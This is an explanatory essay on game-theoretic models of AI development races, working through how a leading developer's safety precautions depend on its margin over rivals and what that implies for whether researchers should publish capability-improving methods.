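# AI race models in which a smaller lead means more risk, and what they imply for publishing research

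## From a published result to a riskier race: the argument and its terms

An AI race is a contest in which several developers, whether companies or states, each try to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Philosophers and economists have written mathematical models of such races since the early 2010s. The modeller specifies who competes, what each competitor wants and what it can choose, then works out what competitors will do if each pursues its own interest. In many of these models, developers choose how much care to take. Testing and safeguards take time, so a developer that skimps on them moves faster but is more likely to build something that does enormous harm. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; report 2013, journal article 2016) describes a race in which the leading developer's care can depend on how close its nearest rival is.

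If real developers behave that way, a paper that helps trailing developers catch up could make the leading developer less careful. This risk would remain even if every reader were honest, unlike the usual worry about a dangerous paper, which is that somebody will misuse it to build a weapon. Nick Bostrom later discussed this worry about races, among others, when he wrote about openness in AI development.

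Suppose a university researcher finds a training method that produces a more capable model from the same computing power. The leading developer found the method a year ago and told nobody, and its rivals do not have it. Should the researcher publish? The method is no use to a terrorist. Publication would let others check it, save them from repeating the work and make good models cheaper. It would also narrow the leading developer's lead over its rivals.

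The case is broadly realistic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates efficiency gains from techniques shared across the field from those due to a developer's proprietary techniques, and finds the two comparable. It also finds that proprietary techniques matter less at the frontier than in making smaller models perform well with little computing power, so a real secret might help a developer more with building small models than with the race to be first. Published methods do spread to other researchers, who began applying DeepSeek's after the Chinese company described how it had trained its reasoning model R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

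The argument that publication has a safety cost in such a case runs as follows.

1. The publication helps the followers more than it helps the leader.
2. It therefore narrows the leader's margin.
3. A leader with a narrower margin takes fewer precautions.
4. Fewer precautions by the leader raise the total risk of disaster.

So helping followers counts against publishing, though the benefits of publishing may still be larger. The argument also assumes that the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead shrinks. If a smaller lead left those precautions unchanged, helping followers would not add risk in this way, and if it made the leader more careful, helping them would reduce risk.

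### The terms

The *leader* is the developer with the highest capability. The *follower* is the developer ranked second, while *followers* are all the developers behind the leader. *Capability* is how far a developer would get in the race if it took no precautions, measured in whatever units the model uses. It lumps together talent, data, computing power and know-how, which is crude but keeps the mathematics manageable.

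The *margin*, written Δ, is the leader's capability minus the follower's. If the leader is at 1.2 and the follower at 0.7, the margin is 0.5. If the researcher then publishes, the leader learns nothing new and stays at 1.2, while the follower rises to 0.9, so the margin falls to 0.3. A *spillover* is the capability a developer gains from research published by others. Here it is 0.2 for the follower and zero for the leader.

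A developer's *safety level*, s, measures its precautions on a scale from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also treat the winner's safety level as the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.8 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. Precautions slow a developer down, which gives it a reason to drop them.

In these models, a *disaster* harms everyone, including a developer that took every precaution and lost the race. *Disaster risk* is the probability that the race ends in a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but bear the risk themselves. A careful developer can lose to a reckless rival but is not harmed by the rival's accident. The publication argument requires a disaster that harms everyone, because it is based on the danger that the leader's carelessness poses to the world, not just to the leader.

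The last term is *enmity*, e, which measures how bad a rival's success is for a developer. Armstrong and colleagues assign a developer a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. A developer with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A firm can have high enmity without hating its rivals, for example because it expects the winner to take the whole market.

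### How both sides come to cut precautions

In this example, two equally capable developers, A and B, can each be careful, with a safety level of 1, or cut corners, with a safety level of 0.8. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one cuts corners, it has a 75% chance. Enmity is 1, so a rival's success is worth nothing. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published model; only the scoring follows Armstrong and colleagues. Each cell shows A's expected payoff, then B's.

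| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| **A cuts corners** | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Each entry is a developer's probability of winning multiplied by its probability of then avoiding disaster. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival wins with probability 0.75 and then avoids disaster with probability 0.8, which gives 0.60. Its careful rival wins with probability 0.25 and never causes a disaster, which gives 0.25. When both cut corners, each wins with probability 0.5 and then avoids disaster with probability 0.8, which gives 0.40.

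A does better by cutting corners whether B is careful (0.60 against 0.50) or cuts corners too (0.40 against 0.25). The same is true for B, so both cut corners. Each then expects 0.40, when both would have had 0.50 by being careful, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 20 percent.

Mutual corner-cutting is the *Nash equilibrium* of this game, meaning that no developer gains by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers call on governments, rivals and outside bodies to restrain the whole field because they see no safe way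 to slow down on their own, which is also the position of A and B in the game.

The dilemma depends on the numbers, however. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, a developer facing a careful rival expects 0.75 from being careful and 0.725 from cutting corners, so it no longer gains by cutting corners. If its rival cuts corners, it still does better by doing the same (0.60 rather than 0.55). The game now has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both cut corners, and what each developer does depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt. More danger has the same effect as less enmity. If enmity is 1 again but cutting corners lowers the safety level to 0.6 instead of 0.8, cutting corners against a careful rival yields 0.45, less than the 0.50 from staying careful.

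Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also show that a race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the odds and payoffs. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that holds back while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the extra chance of winning from accelerating alone, multiplied by the gain from winning, exceeds the shared loss. When c is greater, both countries holding back is also an equilibrium. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* considers a starker choice, between building superintelligent AI and pausing, and puts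 the threshold at a level many developers would recognise. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make a mutual pause stable.

The table explains why rivals might cut precautions at all, but the publication argument depends on a more specific claim, that a leader cuts them *further* when the follower gets closer. A and B are equals, as are the two countries in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, so neither model has a lead that could shrink. A modeller has to put one developer ahead to examine the claim.

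### Which models bear on which premise

Models of how knowledge spreads address the premise that publication helps followers more than the leader. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) distinguishes settings where everyone can see the best current solution, so anyone can make the next small improvement, from settings where its owners withhold it, so outsiders must beat a target they cannot observe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the spread of knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the follower's capability gap each month, on top of the follower's own research. This help stops if the follower overtakes the leader, and the leader gets nothing from diffusion. In the researcher's case the premise is true by construction, since the leader already has the method.

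Outside that case it is an open question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes fast imitation: several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But the same analysis points out that large laboratories also read the literature, and that some methods, such as the transformer architecture, give bigger gains to developers with more computing power. A method that is new to everyone could therefore widen the lead, and an outside researcher will rarely know what the leader already has. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the related concern that laboratories may also keep safety techniques to themselves, leaving competitors to push ahead without them.

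If a paper helps the second-ranked developer more than the leader, the lead Δ shrinks by the difference. A paper that helps only the fifth-ranked developer, without lifting it past the second, leaves Δ unchanged. Choosing units for Δ is harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes the capability gap from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. If progress speeds up, a constant six-month lag corresponds to a growing capability gap. Public estimates are usually given in months, and no fixed rate converts them into a value of Δ. For example, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead.

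The models relevant to the claim that a smaller lead makes the leader less careful are those in which developers consider their rivals when choosing their precautions or speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) divides these models into static and dynamic games. In static games, such as that of Armstrong and colleagues, each developer decides once. In dynamic games, such as Fudenberg and Koh's own, a leader can speed up, slow down or pause as it watches the follower's progress. The difference matters here because a leader that can pause has a use for its lead that a leader making one irrevocable choice does not.

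This premise also has some support in what developers write about themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises that if the company has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presented an earlier version of that clause as a sign that guardrails were loosening. The promise lapses when the lead shrinks, but it is less clear whether the precautions would too, because the policy adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In the essay *2028*, the company said more directly that if Chinese laboratories were level or close behind, firms in both countries would probably feel more pressure to release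 models without prudent safety measures. Although this claim helps the essay argue for policies that would preserve the American lead, it is still a leading developer's description of the mechanism that the argument needs.

The last step, from the leader's precautions to total risk, depends on whose AI can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can. If the leader wins, its safety level then completely determines the disaster risk, and the premise follows from the definitions. *Agreements Have a Clock* drops this assumption. The follower's systems are also hazardous, and the follower's own safety knowledge reduces that hazard. A publication then affects total risk through both the leader's reaction and what the follower does with its new capability, so a calculation that tracks only the leader misses part of the effect. Anthropic reasons similarly in its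 policy, where it says that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers and gives this as its reason for not binding itself unilaterally to the measures it recommends to the industry.

### What a formal model can settle

A formal model can show that certain assumptions lead to a certain conclusion, which lets a critic find the assumption the conclusion most depends on. In the table above, changing one number from 0.8 to 0.6 turned a game with one bad outcome into a game with a good outcome that both sides could keep to. It would be easy to miss that when arguing about "race dynamics" in prose.

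Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model's results depend on its assumptions. If coming second had advantages, because a latecomer can build on the pioneer's work, the incentives would change. If haste caused small accidents and a public backlash, accelerating might not bring a country closer to winning. If speed and danger were unrelated, the game's central trade-off would disappear. Armstrong and colleagues likewise call their model simple and list refinements, including uncertain information about capability, levels of enmity that differ between pairs of developers, and a race that unfolds over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that competition need not reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all push developers toward safety.

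No such model can establish by itself how large the effect is in the world. Some modellers fit their equations to data or forecasts, but *Agreements Have a Clock* still assumes the differences between leader and follower in productivity and safety. The researcher's margin of 0.5 is in invented units. Suppose a model implies that the fall to 0.3 raises disaster risk by some number of percentage points. To apply that number to a real paper, somebody would have to measure how much the paper helps the follower, in the same units as the leader's precautions, and then find out whether the leader notices and how it responds.

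## The 2016 model: how the margin sets the leader's safety

Armstrong and colleagues model a single race among n developers to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a fixed capability, c, and chooses its safety level, s. Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level determines the probability of a disaster. As before, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e if there is no disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is one.

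Since s is subtracted from the score, taking every precaution lowers a team's score by as much as losing one unit of capability. If the leader is 0.5 ahead in capability and takes every precaution, the follower can draw level by dropping half of its own precautions.

The model assigns each developer's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. So µ measures how far apart developers can be, compared with the speed they can gain by cutting precautions. When µ is 10, a developer with a capability of 5 cannot catch one with a capability of 8, even if it drops all its precautions. When µ is 0.2, nobody can be more than 0.2 ahead, and any rival can close that gap by dropping a fifth of its precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret µ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty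 of making it fully safe. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, though they suggest steering research toward approaches in which taking risks gains a developer little.

A leader can respond to its margin only if it knows the margin. Armstrong and colleagues solve three versions of the game, and the formula for the leader's safety comes from the one in which every developer knows everyone's capability. In the other two, capabilities are hidden, which changes the calculation.

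### Why the leader stops at Δ/e

Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s₁. To finish first, the follower has to make up the whole margin by cutting precautions, so its own safety level must be below s₁ − Δ. If it goes just below that, it wins, and its expected payoff is almost exactly s₁ − Δ, the probability that its AI then causes no disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s₁. Undercutting pays only if

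s₁ − Δ > s₁(1 − e), which simplifies to s₁ > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e, but if it took more, the follower would cut its own precautions and overtake it. The leader has no reason to take fewer, because it is already winning and would only make its own AI more dangerous. So the leader's safety level is Δ/e and the disaster risk is 1 − Δ/e. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the safety level is 1 and the risk is zero.

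In the researcher's case after publication, the leader is at 1.2 and the follower at 0.9. With enmity at 0.5, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, for an expected payoff slightly under 0.3. Its expected payoff from losing is half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader had chosen 0.8 instead, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.5, and it would have preferred that to the 0.4 it expected from losing.

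In this equilibrium the leader always wins, and no other team builds an AI. Teams ranked below the follower would have to cut safety even further than the follower would to get ahead. All the danger comes from the leader's AI, which is less safe than it would be without competition from the follower.

This resembles a price war between two shops that sell the same product. The shop with lower costs can charge only as much as keeps its rival from undercutting it, so its profit shrinks with its cost advantage and is zero when the advantage is zero. Likewise, for any enmity above zero, the leader's safety is zero and disaster is certain when Δ is zero. This is hard to believe of two laboratories that know exactly where they stand and care only slightly about who wins. The result depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins the race, however small the difference.

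### How enmity changes the cost of a publication

With enmity at 1, the disaster risk is 0.5 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.7 at a margin of 0.3, so the publication adds 0.2 to the risk by narrowing the margin. With enmity at 0.5, the risks are 0 and 0.4, so the same publication adds twice as much. The table extends the comparison to other values. Armstrong and colleagues do not make this comparison, but every entry follows from their formula, apart from rounding.

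| Enmity (e) | Risk at margin 0.5 | Risk at margin 0.3 | Added by the publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

At any margin below the enmity e, higher enmity raises the risk but makes it less sensitive to changes in the margin. Each unit of margin lost adds 1/e to the risk, so the increase per unit is 1 when enmity is 1 and 2 when enmity is 0.5. A fierce race is already dangerous with a margin of 0.5, so there is less safety left to lose. In a mild race, the margin may exceed e both before and after the publication, and the leader then takes full precautions in both cases. The publication does the most harm between these extremes, when the margin starts at exactly e and falls below it.

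The likely level of enmity depends on how bad developers think a disaster would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, score a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 1 − W and a disaster as −C, where W is the winner's advantage. They let C exceed 1, so that a disaster can be worse than winning is good. They describe this as a departure from the 2016 model, but their payoffs can be rescaled to match that model's. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so adding C to all three payoffs and dividing by 1 + C changes nobody's choices. The payoffs then become 1, 1 − W/(1 + C) and 0, which are those of the 2016 model with e = W/(1 + C).

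Suppose that a rival's success is worth nothing to a developer (W = 1). Enmity, e, is then 1 if a disaster is no worse than losing, 0.5 if it is as bad as winning is good, and 0.2 if it is four times as bad as that. With e at 0.2, a margin of 0.3 is more than enough for full safety. Developers can therefore badly want to win and still have low enmity in the model's sense, as long as they fear disaster much more than losing. For developers who consider extinction far worse than coming second, the formula implies that the researcher's paper does not reduce safety at all.

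Publishing might also change enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce it, along with building trust and merging into joint projects. They do not mention that sharing a discovery can also narrow the margin. The leader's safety depends on Δ/e, so a publication leaves safety unchanged if enmity falls in the same proportion as the margin. In the researcher's case the margin falls by 40 percent, so enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.6. One paper probably wouldn't reduce enmity that much, but a long habit of open publication might.

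A contract could reduce the risk further. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which developers promise to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. This leaves them less to compete for, which lowers their effective enmity, the enmity that matters to their decisions. If they pledge half of the prize and value the donations as much as their own winnings, effective enmity halves. At a margin of 0.3, that would cut the risk from 0.7 to 0.4. The clause has a smaller effect if developers value the donations less.

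The researcher's publication also leaves the follower worse off, even though the follower gains capability. When the follower loses, its expected payoff is 1 − e times the leader's safety level. At an enmity of 0.5, publication therefore lowers the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.6 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.3. The follower would have lost either way, but now the winner is more dangerous. It would commit to not reading the paper if it could do so in a way the leader could verify.

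### Averaging over many races

The calculations so far start from a known margin. Somebody deciding on a general policy toward publication might want the average risk over all the margins that could arise. When n developers draw their capabilities evenly from 0 to µ, the expected gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is below e, no margin can reach the level at which risk disappears, and Armstrong and colleagues obtain an average disaster risk of

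1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

When µ is above e, some races have margins greater than e. The formula above would give those races a negative risk, so the paper adds a correction, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

With two developers, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, the expected margin is one third and the average risk is 0.67. Halving µ to 0.5 halves the expected margin and raises the average risk to 0.83, an increase of 0.17 before rounding. At an enmity of 0.5, the same change raises the risk from 0.42 to 0.67, an increase of 0.25. Lower enmity again goes with a lower risk, but one that rises more steeply as µ falls.

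Risk in individual races varies widely around these averages. With two developers and µ at 1, the margin is below 0.5 in three races out of four, and below 0.1 in about one race in five. If enmity is 1, the disaster risk in those closest races is above 90 percent. With µ at 10 and enmity at 0.5, by contrast, the average risk is only about 5 percent. Bova and colleagues take two developers with µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5 as their typical competition, "neither especially safe nor especially dangerous". The formula gives an average risk of 23 percent for that case.

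Halving µ is a much bigger change than the researcher's publication would make. It makes all the developers more alike in capability, as years of open research might, without changing how many there are. µ could also halve without any developer catching up, because it measures capability relative to the time that precautions take. This would happen if cutting corners saved twice as much time.

### A range of equilibria

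The derivation above shows how much safety the leader can choose and still win, but not that the leader will choose that much. When e is below 1, the game has other equilibria. Armstrong and colleagues report only the safest one. The others follow from the model's payoffs if the leader wins ties in score.

With enmity at 0.5 and the margin at 0.3 again, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower 0.3 in the published equilibrium, which gives them equal scores. If the follower instead takes no precautions, the leader has to drop to 0.3, because it would lose the race at any higher safety level. The follower cannot overtake, because its safety level cannot go below zero, and it loses nothing by being reckless, because it never builds its AI. This is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to every leader safety level from 0.3 to 0.6.

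In general, the leader's safety can lie anywhere between Δ and Δ/e, with 1 as the upper limit, while the follower's is lower by Δ. The range is a single value when e is 1, but it can be wide for other values of e. For example, when the margin and enmity are both 0.5, the formula gives perfect safety, but the risk can be anywhere from zero to 0.5. Only a margin of at least 1 rules out risk in every equilibrium, because the follower then cannot catch up.

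If developers always end up in the safest equilibrium, a publication that cuts the leader's margin from 0.5 to 0.3 raises risk from 0 to 0.4. If they always end up in the most dangerous one, it raises risk from 0.5 to 0.7. A smaller margin means more risk in both cases, but each unit of lost margin adds 1/e to the risk in the safest equilibrium and only 1 in the most dangerous. Publication could lower risk, however, if it also shifted developers from one kind of equilibrium to another. Moving from the most dangerous equilibrium at a margin of 0.5 to the safest at 0.3 would lower the risk from 0.5 to 0.4.

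There is good reason, however, to expect the safest equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might reach equilibrium through a series of small cuts to safety, each in response to the last. If both start at full safety, they reach the safest equilibrium first. With the margin at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the follower drops its safety just below 0.7 to get ahead, and the leader then cuts its own slightly to get back in front. The cuts continue until the leader reaches 0.6, when the follower no longer gains by undercutting.

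The more dangerous equilibria also require strange behaviour from the follower, which takes few precautions or none only because it is sure to lose. If it had any chance of winning, it would be risking a disaster with an AI that it expected to be worth less to it than the leader's success. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the follower such a chance in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where two states compete and a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. They prove that when capabilities are known, this game has only one equilibrium in which neither side randomises. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, again capped at 1, and the follower's approaches (1 − e) times that. With the numbers above, these limits are 0.6 and 0.3. A little luck therefore selects the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues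 reported.

### What the result assumes

In the 2016 model, a single winner takes the prize, so a follower that gets even slightly ahead gains the full difference between winning and losing. The leader therefore has to worry about the follower's best possible cut in safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead models two developers that go through many rounds and share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, so being slightly faster earns a slightly larger share. A developer that ignores safety may also be found out, in which case customers reject its products and it earns nothing. Both changes weaken the temptation that produces Δ/e, although neither removes the advantage of speed.

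In the model, the race also stops as soon as somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues keep this assumption but list it as a limitation of their model, because a loser might carry on and build its own system. That would affect both the probability of losing control and the choices that lead up to it.

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. They argue in a footnote that a careless developer that gets a disastrous AI first has still won the race. This argument works if there is one decisive moment, but less well if there are many dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's precautions. In their simulations with known capabilities and an enmity of 0.9, disaster risk rises steadily as the loser's weight grows from zero to one half. This is because the loser is usually less careful, and because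 each side benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer.

Using a weighted average of the leader's and follower's safety levels in the 2016 model, with luck left out, changes the effect of the researcher's publication. At an enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions and the leader chooses a safety level of Δ. If both teams count equally, overall safety is half of Δ, so the risk is 0.75 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.85 at a margin of 0.3. The race is more dangerous than before, but the publication adds only 0.1 to the risk, because the leader's reaction now determines only half of overall safety.

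The one-for-one trade of safety for speed is perhaps the model's most arbitrary assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept it in their own model, but an August 2023 manuscript of their article called it restrictive, along with the assumption that developers know exactly what their safety work achieves. They cite earlier work by Trager and others in which states choose higher safety levels when the trade-off is more concave, meaning that the first precautions slow development only a little and the last ones slow it a lot. For example, suppose that a safety level of s reduces capability by s² instead of s. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is then the square root of Δ. The risk is 0.29 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.45 at a margin of 0.3, so the publication adds 0.16 to a risk that starts much lower than under the one-for-one trade.

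If every precaution slowed a team down less, the effect would be the same as a larger margin. When full safety sets a team back k units instead of one, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(ke), so a technique that cut the setback from every precaution by 40 percent would exactly offset the narrowing of the margin from 0.5 to 0.3. A paper that improved capability and also reduced how much precautions slow teams down could therefore be harmless on balance, or even beneficial.

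Other modellers have dropped the subtraction and given developers a budget instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) has competitors split their spending between safety and performance, and the price of computing power affects the split. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. These models describe a company more naturally, but they are harder to solve. Jensen and colleagues find their equilibria numerically, one set of values at a time, whereas the 2016 model gives a single fraction as its answer.

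The 2016 model also lets the leader take any amount of precaution, so even the slightest loss of margin makes it slightly less safe. Roussel and colleagues doubt that governments decide in this way. In their model, each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85, so the leader's safety changes only when its margin crosses a threshold. For a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, in which a disaster is no worse than losing, their equations imply that a leader facing a racing follower prefers to pause as long as its margin is above roughly 0.29. The fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would not change its choice, but a fall to 0.28 would. If real decisions are this coarse, most publications have no effect on the leader's precautions, but an occasional one has a large effect, and nobody is likely to know in advance which ones will.

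Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that observation and coordination over time cannot arise in a one-shot game like the 2016 model. In their model, a firm that stops developing knows that its rival will see it stop and may do the same. Developers in the 2016 model cannot influence each other this way, because each has already chosen by the time it sees the other's choice. The 2016 model therefore fits awkwardly with the story of small successive cuts to safety. If developers do respond to one another step by step, they might also learn to stop cutting, a possibility that a one-move game leaves out.

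Finally, the model assumes that all developers have the same enmity and regard the disaster as equally bad. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the second assumption. They find that expected safety rises or stays the same as the disaster becomes worse for the competitors on average, and that a cautious state lowers its own safety when its rival is less cautious. The 2016 derivation suggests that the rival matters even more when the two developers differ in enmity. The e in Δ/e comes from the follower's comparison between undercutting and losing, so the leader's safety is limited by the follower's enmity and not by its own.

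The effect of a publication therefore depends on who catches up. Suppose a publication cuts the leader's margin from 0.5 to 0.3. If the follower's enmity is 0.25, because it would be fairly content to see the leader succeed, the leader will still take full precautions, however much it wants to win. If the follower's enmity is 1, the publication adds 0.2 to the risk, even if the leader is relaxed about losing. The leader must also know how the follower feels, and laboratories and governments are not very reliable judges of their rivals' motives.

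None of the numbers in the 2016 model come from data. Armstrong and colleagues drew their curves for two and five developers, at enmities of 0.5 and 1, to show whether risk rises or falls. They did not estimate µ or e for any actual race. *To regulate or not*, written three years after the journal article, gave the lack of sufficient data as a reason for modelling AI races. The more ambitious *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates several reasons why competing developers move too fast and computes the size of each over a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. The 2016 model was an illustration, and Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract that their results point toward safer ways of developing AI if the same results persist in more realistic models.

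## What a publication changes: the margin, the number of rivals and the pace

If the leader's safety level is Δ/e, any change in capabilities changes the disaster risk, so a publication's effect on risk can be worked out from what each developer gains by reading it. A developer's *spillover weight* is the change in disaster risk per unit of capability that the publication gives it. Armstrong and colleagues do not define this quantity, but their formula implies a value for every developer in the race.

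### The weight of each developer

While the margin is smaller than e, each unit of margin lost adds 1/e to the risk. The follower's weight is therefore 1/e. The leader's weight is −1/e, because its gains widen the margin. Developers ranked third or lower do not affect the margin, so their weight is zero. If one of them overtakes the follower, it becomes the follower, and its further gains have a weight of 1/e.

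The researcher's paper adds 0.2 to the follower's capability and nothing to the leader's. With enmity at 1, the follower's weight is 1, so the paper raises the risk from 0.5 to 0.7. The table compares this paper with others the researcher might have written, keeping enmity at 1 and adding a third developer with a capability of 0.4.

| What the paper gives | Leader | Follower | Third | Margin | Risk |
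|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to the follower | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 to the leader | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 to the third developer | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to everyone | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 percent to everyone | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A paper that adds the same amount to every developer's capability leaves the risk unchanged, because the leader's gain and the follower's gain cancel out. A paper that raises everyone's capability by the same percentage makes the race slightly safer, because the leader starts with more capability and so gains more in absolute terms, which widens its lead. If the leader gains 10 percent, the follower has to gain about 17 percent to keep the margin at 0.5. The premise that publication helps followers more than the leader therefore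 has to be about absolute gains, and a chart on which the weaker developer improves by the larger percentage does not establish it.

Suppose a published method doubles the effective computing power of everyone who uses it. If capability rises in proportion to computing power, the method widens the lead. If each doubling adds a fixed amount of capability, the lead stays the same. Neither case supports the argument that publishing raises risk by narrowing the lead, unless the leader already has the method.

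The weights depend on a developer's rank, not on how careful it is. In the safest equilibrium, the leader is limited by how fast the follower could go without precautions, however many precautions the follower actually takes. Privately sharing a method with a careful second-placed laboratory therefore adds as much risk as sharing it with a careless one of the same capability. This odd result follows from assuming that all developers have the same preferences, which rules out a developer that stays careful whatever its rivals do.

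### When the follower overtakes the leader

The weights apply only while the ranking stays the same. Suppose the method lifts the follower by 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the leader cannot use it. The follower goes from 0.7 to 1.5 and becomes the new leader, 0.3 ahead of the old one. The risk is 0.7, the same as after the lift of 0.2. A lift of 1.0 puts the new leader 0.5 ahead and brings the risk back to its original 0.5.

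The risk peaks at a lift of 0.5, where the two developers are level. It falls after that because the former follower now leads and has the leader's weight of −1/e. Multiplying the full 0.8 by the follower's weight would have given an increase of 0.8 and an impossible risk above 1.

Even a very generous publication may not be safe, because it also reaches the third developer, and that changes the result.

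| Lift | Risk if only the follower gains | Risk if the third developer gains as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The third developer starts 0.3 behind the follower and stays 0.3 behind it when both gain equally. Once both have passed the old leader, that gap is the new leader's margin, and further equal gains can't widen it. Sharing research privately with one follower can make it the new leader by a large margin, but a paper that everybody reads also helps its nearest competitor.

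For the leader to change, the old leader must also fail to adopt a large improvement that its rivals have adopted. That is unlikely if it reads the same journals, though it might be locked into unsuitable hardware or have committed its research to another approach. Most papers give only a small lift, and the weights describe that case correctly.

### Openness and the option to slow down

A spillover weight measures the effect of giving away capability once. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017) considers openness as a general practice, in which developers promptly release their code and publish their algorithms and ideas. His argument is mostly about time.

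Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so Bostrom expects more developers near the frontier and a closer race at the end. In the running example, perhaps 0.2 of the leader's margin comes from its secret method and 0.3 from its larger data centres. The researcher's paper would then remove the 0.2 and leave the 0.3.

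Bostrom argues that the leader in a close race loses two options, one of which is to pause. Some safety work may be impossible to do in advance because it depends on the details of the finished system. He supposes that designing, building and testing a method of control takes six months after the rest of the AI works. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is only two months ahead would lose its position by pausing, possibly to a less careful developer. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one of them would go ahead without safeguards.

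A leader with close rivals also loses the option of using a safer but slower system. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with a long lead could run the safe one for a while and use the time to find a better method of control, or to secure an international arrangement that keeps faster, more dangerous systems out of use. A leader with rivals close behind would soon lose its lead if it did the same.

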